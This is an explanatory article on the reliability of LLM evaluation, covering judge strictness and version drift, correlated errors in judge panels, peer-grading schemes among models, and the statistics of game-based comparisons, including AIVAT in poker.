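Two versions of a judge can be equally accurate and still give very different scores if one is stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the strictness of 12 judges, each of which marked 977 Brazilian school essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them. All 12 judges still correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant shift does not change a correlation. In a second set of essays,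 in English, two trained human markers differed by about 1 per cent of the scale, and the judges by 15 to 33 per cent.

All five version changes in the study shifted the average mark by more than chance could explain.

| Old version | New version | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
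| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A leaderboard that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 without regrading old answers would make newly added models look much worse than they are. The direction of the shift varied even within the Sonnet family, so an evaluator cannot predict it from earlier updates. The judges ran on Amazon's servers, where software changes may have caused part of the shifts. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

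Sunkavalli expected that the usual check, agreement with human markers, would not reveal these shifts, but agreement changed clearly in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting the judges' strictness would change their ranking by agreement with humans. It did not reliably do so, although the test could detect only large reversals.

Differences in strictness between judges accounted for 16.7 per cent of the variance in a single mark, disagreement between judges about particular essays for another 14.3 per cent, and variation between reruns at a temperature of 0.7 for 7.8 per cent. Subtracting a judge's average strictness therefore removes only part of this variance. With a pass mark of 600, and taking the human scores as correct, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays. A correction based on 100 essays with human scores cut this to 10 per cent but raised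 the share it wrongly passed from 1 to 16 per cent.

A judge's strictness also depends on its instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese instructions, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to strict (Kendall's tau 0.89), but rewording the English instructions changed the order much more (0.56). An adjustment for one set of instructions may therefore be wrong for another.

### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

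Because judges differ so much, evaluators often average the scores of several. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored conversations about emotional support on a ten-point scale. Scores varied about 15 times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge (1.439 against 0.095), so they recommend adding different judges over rerunning the same one.

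Averaging removes only the errors that the judges do not share. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ judges has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

The first term stays the same however many judges the panel has. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the whole expression gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

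$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges already provide 1.96, and with the same correlation no panel, however large, could exceed 2.6.

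The panel's majority verdict was correct on 72 per cent of items. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single judge reached 71.8 per cent on this set and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. But Kohli identified the best judge from the same answers, and an evaluator without an answer key would not know which judge to choose. The average judge was right 67.5 per cent of the time, so the panel still improved on a judge picked at random.

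Votes from one judge asked repeatedly are even more closely related. Yang, Hou and Yang found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from a Qwen3 model on LLMBar, so five votes gave little more information than one. The smallest model's accuracy rose only from 46.3 per cent with one vote to 48.2 per cent with five. Panels drawn from several model families also did worse than independent judges would have.

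Panels are more useful against differences in strictness, where one judge's leniency can offset another's severity. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the typical bias in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data by 35 to 37 per cent, close to the 42 per cent expected if the models' biases were independent. Kohli's result is compatible with Anand's because the model-by-judge variance Anand measured excludes any error that all the judges share.

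Shared errors also make a panel's agreement weaker evidence that its verdict is correct. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9 per cent of those.

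## Models that write the questions and grade one another

In peer evaluation, the competing models judge one another, so the evaluator does not have to choose a separate panel of judges. A model may write questions, answer them and grade answers. It can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, and each task adds its own variance to the scores.

### From one examiner to a council

Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* that GPT-4 marked another model's answers to 100 factual questions and got 18 of the marks wrong. They thought this was mainly because it lacked the knowledge, and had the judge write the questions too, so that it could ask about things it knew. Experts checked GPT-4's answers to 100 of its own questions and found no mistakes. A single examiner may still have gaps and favour certain kinds of answer,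 so Bai and colleagues also proposed "peer-examination", in which every model takes a turn as examiner and a vote combines the results.

Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, used 80 existing questions and had five models compare one another's answers in pairs. In a separate test, they let two graders discuss their verdicts. On 140 questions with expert verdicts, GPT-4 on its own agreed with the experts 72.9 per cent of the time and Claude 67.1 per cent. After a discussion, the pair agreed with the experts 74.3 per cent of the time if GPT-4 spoke first and 72.9 per cent if Claude did. The first speaker rarely changed its verdict, so speaking order can affect the final verdict.

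*Auto-Arena* (2024) automated the whole process. A language model writes the questions, two competitors debate each one over several rounds, and a committee of models discusses the debate before deciding. The discussion raised agreement within the committee by 11 per cent, but greater agreement alone doesn't make the verdicts better, since one member may have persuaded the others.

In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), each of 20 models expanded five short scenarios into dilemmas about personal conflicts, answered all 100 dilemmas, and compared every model's answers with those of a baseline model, Qwen1.5-32B. With every vote counted individually, the council could tell apart 90.5 per cent of the pairs of models, against 53.3 per cent for the average single judge. Much of this gain probably comes from treating 20 verdicts on the same two answers as separate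 evidence, which narrows the confidence intervals. With one majority vote per comparison, the council told apart 73.7 per cent of pairs, the same as its best single judge, Mistral Large.

The winner was Qwen1.5-110B, which ranked 20th on Chatbot Arena at the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it benefited because the baseline was a smaller model from the same family.

### Giving better answerers more votes

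The council gave each model one vote. Li, Patel and Du instead give more weight to graders whose own answers score well. Let $W_{r,c}$ be the win rate that grader $r$ gives to competitor $c$, and let $\alpha_r$ be the grader's weight. The weights start out equal and add up to 1. Each round computes every competitor's score $S_c$ and then turns the scores into new weights:

$$S_c = \sum_r \alpha_r W_{r,c}, \qquad \alpha_c^{\text{new}} = \frac{S_c - S_{\min}}{\sum_d (S_d - S_{\min})}.$$

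The rounds continue until the scores stop changing. The competitor with the lowest score, $S_{\min}$, always gets a weight of zero for the next round.

Suppose that three models, A, B and C, give the following win rates, including to themselves, as *PRD* allows.

| | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to A | 75% | 60% | 15% |
| According to B | 65% | 65% | 20% |
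| According to C | 25% | 30% | 95% |
| Equal votes | 55% | 52% | 43% |
| Final weighted score | 70% | 62% | 17% |

With equal votes, C is only 12 points behind A. But C is last, so it loses its vote, and A and B get 58 and 42 per cent of the weight. C's score then drops to 17 per cent, and further rounds change little. The arithmetic is the same whether C is a bad grader or the only one to mark down a mistake that A and B both make and reward in each other's answers.

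The result can also depend on the starting weights. If C starts with half the voting weight and A and B with a quarter each, the same procedure ends with C at 90 per cent, B at 32 and A at 28. Li, Patel and Du offer a proof that the process settles on a single answer, but only for a simpler version without the step that sets the lowest weight to zero.

*PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) learns the graders' weights by adjusting them until they correlate as closely as possible with the graders' own scores as answerers. It then removes the lowest-scoring grader and repeats the process until 60 per cent of the graders are gone. Because it uses no human verdicts, this method too can settle on a ranking that is self-consistent but wrong.

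### Whether better answerers grade better

To test the assumption on 15 models, Ning and colleagues set the weights by hand according to the human ranking. The table shows how well each resulting ranking correlated with the human one.

| Weights | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest models count most | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| All count equally | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
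| Strongest models count most | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Learned weights | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Setting the weights by hand to favour the strongest models improved on equal votes by only 0.01 or 0.02. The learned weights did much better, even though the hand-set weights used the correct ranking, probably in part because the learned weights reduce the influence of poor graders further. Results improved as the program removed graders, and its own measure of fit was best after it had removed nine of the 15. The pool included some very weak models from 2023, so the benefit might be much smaller among today's leading models. A single strong judge, Claude 3, matched the learned weights on Chatbot Arena (0.90) but did worse on the other two sets (0.85 and 0.79).

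In *PRD*, GPT-4 was both the best answerer and the most accurate grader, agreeing with people on 64.3 per cent of comparisons. Claude was the second-best answerer but agreed with people on only 60.7 per cent, less than GPT-3.5 (62.1 per cent), the fourth-best answerer. The weighting still gave Claude 37.7 per cent of the votes. With these weights, the graders' combined verdicts agreed with people on 67.3 per cent of comparisons. Weighting brought the competitors' scores closer to the human ones, but equal votes had already put all five in the right order.

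The council's results give the assumption less support. Zhao and colleagues found only weak correlations between a model's score as an answerer and several measures of its judging, which assessed consistency rather than accuracy. Mistral Large came 15th of 20 as an answerer but separated more pairs of models than any other judge. Gemini 1.0 Pro came fourth as an answerer, but only 35 per cent of its verdicts stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

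### Eight models in a league

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *League of LLMs*, had eight models from early 2025 examine one another in maths and programming, with five runs in each subject. In each run, every model wrote one difficult question and a reference answer. The other seven models answered it, and all eight graded the answers, though no model graded its own. In maths the graders ranked the answers, and the ranks were converted to points from 0 to 6. In programming they gave marks out of 100.

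| Model | Maths points | Standard deviation between maths runs | Programming mark | Other models' average mark on its programming questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.14 | 0.39 | 89.6 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.19 | 0.36 | 77.9 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.88 | 0.26 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| o3-mini | 3.57 | 0.33 | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| o1 | 3.42 | 0.20 | 76.3 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.85 | 0.38 | 67.2 | 73.8 |
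| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.55 | 0.65 | 60.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 1.82 | 0.41 | 55.6 | 68.6 |

Gemini's lead is clear in both subjects, but the order in the middle of the maths table is less certain. GPT-4.1 is 0.31 points ahead of o3-mini, and if their scores vary independently, a single run would reverse their order about 23 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues report that most of the maths gaps are statistically significant, but their test treats 1,960 grades as independent when there were only 40 questions. They report a p-value below 0.001 for the gap between Claude and Qwen, but that gap is only about two standard errors when calculated from the five runs.

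The paper's main figure for stability is a "Top-k consistency" of 70.7 per cent, which it describes as the overlap between the top four models in different runs. The published values instead fit the overlap between two graders' lists for the same question. Because each grader leaves itself out of its list, two graders' top-six lists must overlap by 83.9 per cent on average, however they rank the answers, and the paper reports 84.0 per cent. On this reading, 70.7 per cent measures agreement among graders, and random rankings would score about 56 per cent.

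OpenAI's three models gave one another's programs 79.9 marks on average and other models' programs 70.9. Guo and colleagues say that this gap may reflect favouritism, better answers, or both. Their full grid of marks suggests that the gap is mostly due to better answers, because the other five models also gave OpenAI's programs about seven marks more than they gave one another's. Favouritism would then account for about two of the nine marks.

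The rankings were also compared with existing tests. The programming ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with LiveCodeBench and 0.52 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking. The maths ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with MATH500 and 0.71 with AIME 2024. Those two sets of maths problems had a correlation of 0.98 with each other. These figures are imprecise because they come from only eight models.

A model that writes questions can also write misleading reference answers. Guo and colleagues present one of Gemini's questions as professional-level work. The task is to find the value at $s=0$ of the analytic continuation of $\sum a_n/n^s$, where $a_n$ is 1 if the sum of the base-3 digits of $n$ is even and −1 if it is odd. Every power of 3 is odd, so a number and its base-3 digit sum are both even or both odd. The terms therefore alternate in sign, and the value is −1/2, a textbook result. Gemini's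 reference answer is an infinite sum of logarithms that equals −1/2 but does not look like it. Most models reportedly got the question wrong, but a grader that relied on the reference could have rejected the simplest correct answer. At least three people had checked each question and reference answer without finding an inconsistency.

### Twelve models and 420 questions

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) tested a system originally called PeerRank on 12 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and graded every answer from 1 to 10. To measure bias, the models did all the grading three times: once with names hidden and answers shuffled, once with names visible, and once with the answers in a fixed order. The ranking uses only the 55,440 grades that models gave one another's answers when names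 were hidden and answers were shuffled.

Most models gave their own answers higher marks than their peers did. Showing the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. The model whose answers came first in the fixed order scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the answers were shuffled. Each model kept the same position throughout the fixed-order runs, so the difference could come from the position or from something about that model.

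Higher-ranked models tended to be harsher graders (a correlation of −0.685). This is partly arithmetic, because a strong model never grades its own good answers, which lowers the average mark it gives. A harsh grader also lowers every score except its own. If one of the 12 models marks two points lower than the rest, each of its rivals loses 2/11, or 0.18 points. When Margalit and colleagues corrected for strictness in two ways, the top five stayed the same and no model moved more than two places.

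The researchers had the models answer questions from two public tests with known answers, then grade the responses. Across the 12 models, peer scores had a correlation of 0.904 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.873 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The models' grades for their own TruthfulQA answers had a correlation of only 0.538 with accuracy. Both tests are old and public, so the graders may have known many of the answers. For the questions the models wrote themselves, one researcher graded 540 answers by hand, and those grades had a correlation of 0.52 with the peer grades. That figure compares grades for individual answers, which are harder to agree on than averages for whole models.

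Margalit and colleagues report only one run, so nobody knows how much the ranking would change with 420 new questions.

### New questions and a changing jury

Rerunning a fixed test such as MT-Bench does not show how much luck in the choice of questions affected the scores, because the questions stay the same. In a peer evaluation, the models usually write new questions for each run, so the model-by-item component in Anand's formula changes every time. Scores therefore vary more between runs, but this variation captures more of the uncertainty.

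But models don't write independent questions. A researcher who read all 420 questions in *Agents-as-Peers* found only 346 distinct tasks. Six models wrote the old puzzle about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes, and five asked for the capital of Australia. Repeated questions make confidence intervals too narrow. If a model does equally well on every copy, the true standard error is at least 10 per cent larger than the one calculated as if all 420 questions were separate ($\sqrt{420/346} \approx 1.10$).

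Some models also do better or worse on their own questions, even when only their peers' grades count. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on the questions it had written, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower. This moves a model's average by at most about 0.04 points with 12 writers, but would move it by up to 0.16 with three.

In *League of LLMs*, models don't answer the questions they wrote, which avoids this problem but gives every model a slightly different exam. o3-mini's programming questions were easy for the models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were hard. Because each skipped its own questions, Claude's exam was about two marks easier than o3-mini's, which is more than the 1.6 marks between second and third place.

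Adding a competitor changes both the questions and the set of graders. If a thirteenth model joined *Agents-as-Peers* with its own 35 questions, about 15 per cent of the grades behind each existing model's score would be new, so that score could rise or fall even though the model had not changed. Removing a competitor takes away its questions and the grades it gave, which can also shift the remaining models' scores. If the graders are weighted, adding or removing one can change every other grader's weight too.

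Peer scores are also relative to the group. In the league's maths contest, each question has a fixed number of points to share out, so if all eight models improved equally, their scores would stay the same. Adding a weak model would raise the others' scores because they could beat it. Marks out of 100 may also depend on the group, though less obviously, because graders see several answers side by side, and a good answer may look worse next to a better one.

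Full peer grading takes more work as the group grows, so Guo and colleagues suggest that a new model could play only a limited number of matches. Using a random 30 per cent of the comparisons, they recovered the full maths ranking exactly and the programming ranking with a correlation of 0.93. But those comparisons came from the same questions and eight graders, so the trial did not test how different questions or graders would affect the ranking.

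### TreeEval's unrepeatable exams

*TreeEval* (Li, Lan and Yang, 2025) makes every exam impossible to repeat, so that nobody can leak the questions or train a model on them. GPT-4 writes the questions and judges the answers, while the competitors only answer. Each session compares one model with a baseline, Mistral 7B.

GPT-4 starts with a question on a broad topic and judges the two models' answers in both orders. If one model clearly wins, that line of questioning usually stops. If they tie, GPT-4 picks up to three subtopics from their answers and asks about those, continuing to a set depth. The questions form a tree with more branches on topics where the models are closely matched. Xwin-LM 13B, which was almost level with the baseline, needed 62 questions on average, and the much stronger Yi-34B needed 32.

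Because every session has new questions, two evaluated models never answer the same ones. The baseline answers every question too, so a hard question is hard for both the baseline and the evaluated model. But the baseline may happen to do better on the topics in one session than in another. Suppose each model's performance varies from question to question with variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the others. If models A and B are each compared with the baseline on the same $n$ questions, the baseline's variation cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, and the error variance of the gap between A and B is $2\sigma^2/n$. If they are compared with it on separate sets of $n$ questions, the baseline's variation is counted twice and the error variance is $4\sigma^2/n$. Each separate set must therefore be twice as large to give the same precision.

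Li, Lan and Yang argue that the rankings are still reliable. They ran three sessions for each of five models and averaged the scores, on a scale from 0 to 5 where 2.5 means level with the baseline. The standard deviation between sessions was at most 0.26, while most adjacent models in the ranking were at least 0.3 points apart. The ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 0.61 for MT-Bench, and only two of 15 pairs of models were in the opposite order. The longer 2024 version of *TreeEval* reports similar scores across five reruns.

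With only three sessions, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one, if scores follow a bell curve. The results for stronger models are also less certain. With Yi-34B as the baseline, Qwen1.5-110B scored 4.03 and Llama 3 70B scored 3.82. Given the reported variances, a single session for each would reverse their order about a third of the time. The paper reports a correlation of 0.94 with AlpacaEval 2.0 for this group, but its printed scores give 0.77, because they rank the top three models in the reverse of AlpacaEval 2.0's order.

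The choice of baseline affects rankings more than Li, Lan and Yang suggest when they write that even a random one gives similar rankings. With Mistral 7B as the baseline, Yi-34B came first of six and Zephyr 7B fourth. With Vicuna 33B as the baseline, Zephyr came first and Yi fourth. Results also varied far more between sessions for some pairings than for others. Yi beat Xwin 3.12 to 1.88 when they faced each other directly, but the standard deviation was 0.63, so an even result was only about one standard deviation away.

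## Chance, seats and prompts in games between models

The rules of a game determine who wins, so no judge's leniency, position bias or self-preference can affect the score. The same is true of the puzzle contests in *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), where pairs of models set each other puzzles written as short programs. A solution is any input that makes the program return "true", so anyone can check an answer by running the program. The model that sets a puzzle must also supply a solution, and it loses the round if that solution fails.

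In some games, the players' opinions of one another help decide the winner. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) compared ten models on 22 games of bargaining, bluffing, alliances and secret teams. One of the games, Survivor, ends with a jury vote.

The result of a game also depends partly on chance, since a model may get good cards, move first or draw the easier role. Both players choose some of their moves at random, and an early choice can affect the rest of the game. A model can also lose because it sends an illegal move or runs out of time.

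### How many games a comparison needs

If two equally good models play 100 games without a draw, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between their ratings is about plus or minus 68 Elo points. A hundred games can therefore show that one model is far better than another, but they provide little evidence about which of two closely matched models is better.

A match of about 380 games is long enough for a measured win rate of 55 per cent to stand out from 50, but it would miss a true advantage of that size about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, an evaluator needs

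$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

games. The 1.96 comes from the 95 per cent confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success, which statisticians call *power*. Half that advantage, a true win rate of 52.5 per cent or 17 Elo points, takes about 3,100 games.

Draws further increase the number of games needed. If half of all games end in a draw and the better model wins 55 per cent of the rest, its average score is only 52.5 per cent. The scores also vary less, which partly compensates, but the evaluator still needs twice as many games because only decisive games help to tell the models apart.

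Google's schedule for Kaggle Game Arena has over 100 chess matches between every pair of models, well short of the 780 needed to detect a 35-point Elo gap with 80 per cent power from head-to-head games alone. Pooling results against shared opponents reduces the number needed. With eight equally strong models and 100 decisive games per pair, the Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap between any two to within about 34 Elo points, as precisely as 400 games between those two alone. Detecting a 35-point gap with 80 per cent power would take about 195 games per pair. These figures assume that results against other models predict the head-to-head result, which fails if A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

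They also assume that each game is independent of the others. Two models that vary their moves very little may play the same opening, or the same whole game, many times. A hundred copies of one game contain no more information than one, so an evaluator may need to vary the starting positions as well as play more games.

### Seats and roles

In some games, the role a model plays matters more than moderate differences in skill. In three of the games that He and colleagues used, a small team with a secret role plays against a larger team that tries to expose it. When GPT-5-mini played both sides, the larger team won 66 per cent of 180 games, an advantage of about 115 Elo points from the role alone.

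An uneven schedule can therefore create a false lead. If one of two equally good models had the larger team in 60 per cent of these games, it would win about 53 per cent of them and appear 22 points stronger. Playing more games on the same schedule would only make the false lead look more certain. To prevent this, He and colleagues had each model in a pair play each side equally often and shuffled the seats.

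Balancing the roles leaves most of the variance in place. When the larger team wins 66 per cent of the time, the variance of a single result within a role is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss. An evaluator who balances the roles therefore needs only about 10 per cent fewer games than one who assigns them at random.

A single rating can also hide large differences between roles. In Resistance, players form teams for missions that hidden Spies try to sabotage. GPT-5-mini was rated 1296 on the Resistance side and 1076 as a Spy, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B was rated 603 and 1050. The two models are 693 points apart in one role and 26 in the other, so the gap between their overall ratings depends largely on the mix of roles they play.

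### Removing the luck of the cards

Poker shows how much luck can affect a game's results. In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over 13 days. It lost by more than nine big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) per 100 hands, a margin that professionals consider huge. Even so, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) point out in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

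Dealing the same cards twice removes some of this luck. Suppose model A gets a pair of kings, model B gets a pair of queens, and A wins 12 chips. The evaluator then deals the same cards with the seats swapped, and B wins 10 chips with the kings. A is two chips ahead after two hands, or one chip per hand, whereas the first hand alone would have made A look 12 chips better.

Such *duplicate deals* suit language models because a model can start the second hand with no memory of the first. If the cards cause three quarters of the variance and their effect cancels completely, the evaluator needs only a quarter as many hands. In practice the effect cancels only partly, because one player may fold where the other stays in, and the later cards then affect only one of the two hands.

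AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, subtracts luck by calculation instead. For each card, it compares the expected result before the card appeared with the estimated result afterwards:

$$\text{adjusted result} = \text{actual result} + (\text{expected value before} - \text{estimated value after}).$$

Suppose each player has put in 50 chips and one card is still to come. Model A wins with 80 per cent of the possible cards, so on average it gains 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30 chips. The table compares exact estimates of the hand's value with poor ones. The poor estimates are +40 after a good card and −20 after a bad one, so their expected value is 28.

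| | Good card (80%) | Bad card (20%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | +50 | −50 | +30 | 40 |
| Correction, exact estimates | −20 | +80 | 0 | 40 |
| Adjusted result | +30 | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| Correction, poor estimates | −12 | +48 | 0 | 24 |
| Adjusted result | +38 | −2 | +30 | 16 |

The corrections average zero in both cases, so even poor estimates do not favour either player. They only leave more noise behind.

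Good poker players also bluff at random, and AIVAT corrects for the luck this adds in the same way if the evaluator knows how likely a player was to choose each action. It also averages over the other cards this player might have held. In a trial with two poker programs, correcting only for the luck of the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18 per cent. Full AIVAT, using one program's known strategy, reduced it by about 69 per cent. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so an evaluation needs about two thirds as many hands with the card correction alone and about a tenth as many with full AIVAT.

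AIVAT helped more when the program DeepStack played human professionals, reducing the standard deviation by 85 per cent. Burch and colleagues equate this to needing 44 times fewer hands. Measured by chips alone, DeepStack trailed one professional by 8.7 big blinds per 100 hands, plus or minus 75. After the AIVAT correction, it led by 41, plus or minus 14.

### Language models against a poker program

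In March 2026, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues used AIVAT to test language models (*GTO Wizard Benchmark*, 2026). Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard's own poker program, whose strategy is known. They estimate that AIVAT cut the standard deviation threefold, so the same precision would otherwise take about 50,000 hands. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost $1,915 and took 636 hours to play 5,000 hands, so whether such a test is affordable depends on this reduction.

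Every model lost, but GPT-5.3 lost the least, at 16 ± 3 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 ± 3.7, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 ± 8.6. If these margins are standard errors, the gap between GPT-5.3 and Opus is 4.4 with a standard error of about 9. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 30.8 ± 4.5, clearly more than GPT-5.3. Grok 4 lost 60 ± 15.1, which is indistinguishable from the 64.6 lost by a simple program that always folds when it can.

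The program plays close to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and it does not adapt. Models therefore do worse against it if they make bets that lose money on average, but not if they are predictable. Provost and colleagues found that the models' bets revealed a good deal about their cards, which an adaptive opponent could exploit.

AIVAT would help much less in a game between two language models, because neither model's exact probabilities are known. Unless the evaluator estimates them by asking for the same decision many times, AIVAT can correct only for the cards. In the trial with two programs, that correction reduced the number of hands needed by only about a third.

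### Forfeits and lost games

A model can lose because its opponent played better or because its own reply was unusable, and a win rate combines the two. In the puzzle duels, a program that crashes or times out counts as a failed answer. In one round, a Claude Opus model found the intended solution but lost the point for putting formatting marks around it.

Most forfeits came from the models that set the puzzles. Across all rounds, 28 per cent of their own solutions were wrong. The table shows how much this affected some models' overall rank.

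| Model | Valid puzzles solved | Own puzzles with a wrong solution | Rank as a solver (of 18) | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 6.2% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 9.7% | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning effort | 89.3% | 66.4% | 5 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 3.2% | 15 | 11 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 53.4% | 95.0% | 17 | 17 |

With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 was a much better solver than Haiku but finished below it, because it forfeited a point on two thirds of its own puzzles. The penalty is fair, since the test includes setting puzzles that one can solve, but a reader who sees only the ratings might conclude that Haiku is better at solving puzzles. Reporting forfeits separately helps prevent this misreading. It also helps when the software changes, since a more lenient parser could turn some forfeits into wins without any change in the models.

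Evaluators also have to decide which failures to count against the model. When He and colleagues received a reply that their software could not read, they treated it as no action and continued the game. They retried failed requests to a company's server and replayed any game that had one. Counting server failures as losses would make the ranking depend partly on how reliable each company's servers were.

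### Why some rankings repeat

Henniger and Poesia ran their tournament of 18 models three times, with 306 duels each time. Each duel had 14 rounds, and the models took turns setting the puzzle. The three rankings had a correlation of 0.95 with one another.

Individual duels were much less predictable than the ranking. Each of the 306 pairings was played three times. The result was the same all three times in 61 per cent of pairings, and each side won at least once in 17.6 per cent. If fair coin tosses had decided the duels, these figures would be 25 and 75 per cent.

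The ranking repeated so well largely because the models differed greatly in strength. GPT-5.4 was rated 1746 and GPT-4o 135, a gap at which the weaker model should win about one game in 10,000. All three results matched in 97 per cent of GPT-4o's pairings, but only 44 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

The order of models with similar ratings is uncertain. The models in third, fourth and fifth place were within 57 points of one another, and each rating had a margin of error of about 90 points. When Henniger and Poesia resampled the duels, the same three models made up the top three in only 61 per cent of the resamples. They conclude that one tournament is enough to recover the ranking, which is reasonable for the broad order but not for models ranked next to each other.

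A repeatable ranking may also reward a narrow skill. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, which scrambles an input in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A model can choose an answer first and build such a puzzle around it. For about 15 per cent of GPT-5.4's valid puzzles, neither the opponent nor GPT-5.4, retrying without its notes, found a solution. Its 300-point lead over GPT-5.5 came mostly from setting puzzles, since the two were almost equal at solving them.

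He and colleagues split the data from a tournament of 4,588 games into random halves and compared the rankings to see how stable they were. Reliability was between 0.89 and 0.94 for three of the five families of games, but 0.68 for economic games and 0.55 for games about alliances. The two less reliable families had only two competitive games each. In the economic games, GPT-5-mini was clearly ahead, but the other nine models were within 64 points of one another, so luck could easily change their order.

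A smaller tournament can reproduce most of a larger one's ranking if it uses games that separate the models well. The six games with secret roles accounted for 43 per cent of the competitive episodes (single plays of a game). The ranking from these six games alone put 42 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the ranking from all 18 competitive games. Part of this agreement is automatic because the full ranking includes the same episodes.

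The tournament's confidence intervals are probably too narrow. In the game Chameleon, one player who does not know a secret word faces four who do. Each match has a single winner, but the rating method counts a separate result for each of the four pairs of opponents. Resampling these results as if they were independent would make the intervals half as wide as they should be. This counting turned each model's 1,012 competitive episodes into about 3,700 results, so some of the 38 pairs of models that the tournament reportedly separates may not be clearly different.

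### Changing the prompt

The instructions to the players can change a result even when the rules stay the same. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MEMO* with Kuhn poker, a simple form of poker with a three-card deck. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, either player can bet one more chip, and the higher card wins unless someone folds. Six models played round-robin tournaments under five prompts that gave the same rules in different styles, including a gladiator's arena, a spy mission and a friendly game night. The rankings differed considerably between prompts, and pairs of models often changed places.

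It is unclear how much of this came from the prompts. The analysis doesn't report the number of games, and it includes no reruns of an unchanged prompt to show how much the rankings would vary by chance. Chance plays a large part in Kuhn poker. Players win or lose one or two chips per hand, while with perfect play on both sides the player who moves first loses an average of only 1/18 of a chip. The rankings of six models of similar strength could therefore change many times even if the prompt stayed the same. Subtracting the disagreement between unchanged reruns, as Yorke did for judges, would separate the effect of the prompts from chance.

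The prompts also differ more than Xie and colleagues suggest by calling them nearly equivalent. The gladiator version calls for "RUTHLESS tactical brilliance" and describes a bet as an assault, while the spiritual version presents folding as a sign of wisdom. A model that follows these hints will change its strategy, betting more under the gladiator prompt and folding more under the spiritual one.

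An experiment by He and colleagues gives firmer evidence that prompts matter, because it compared prompts on matching deals. GPT-5-mini read the rules of three games with secret roles, wrote a strategy guide for each, and revised each guide twice. It then played both sides of each game, with only one side receiving the guide. The guides lowered the model's strength by an average of 157 Elo points, with an interval from 106 to 208. In Resistance, the guide told Spies to sabotage missions in a way that revealed who they were, and they won 2 per cent of games, compared with 33 per cent without it.

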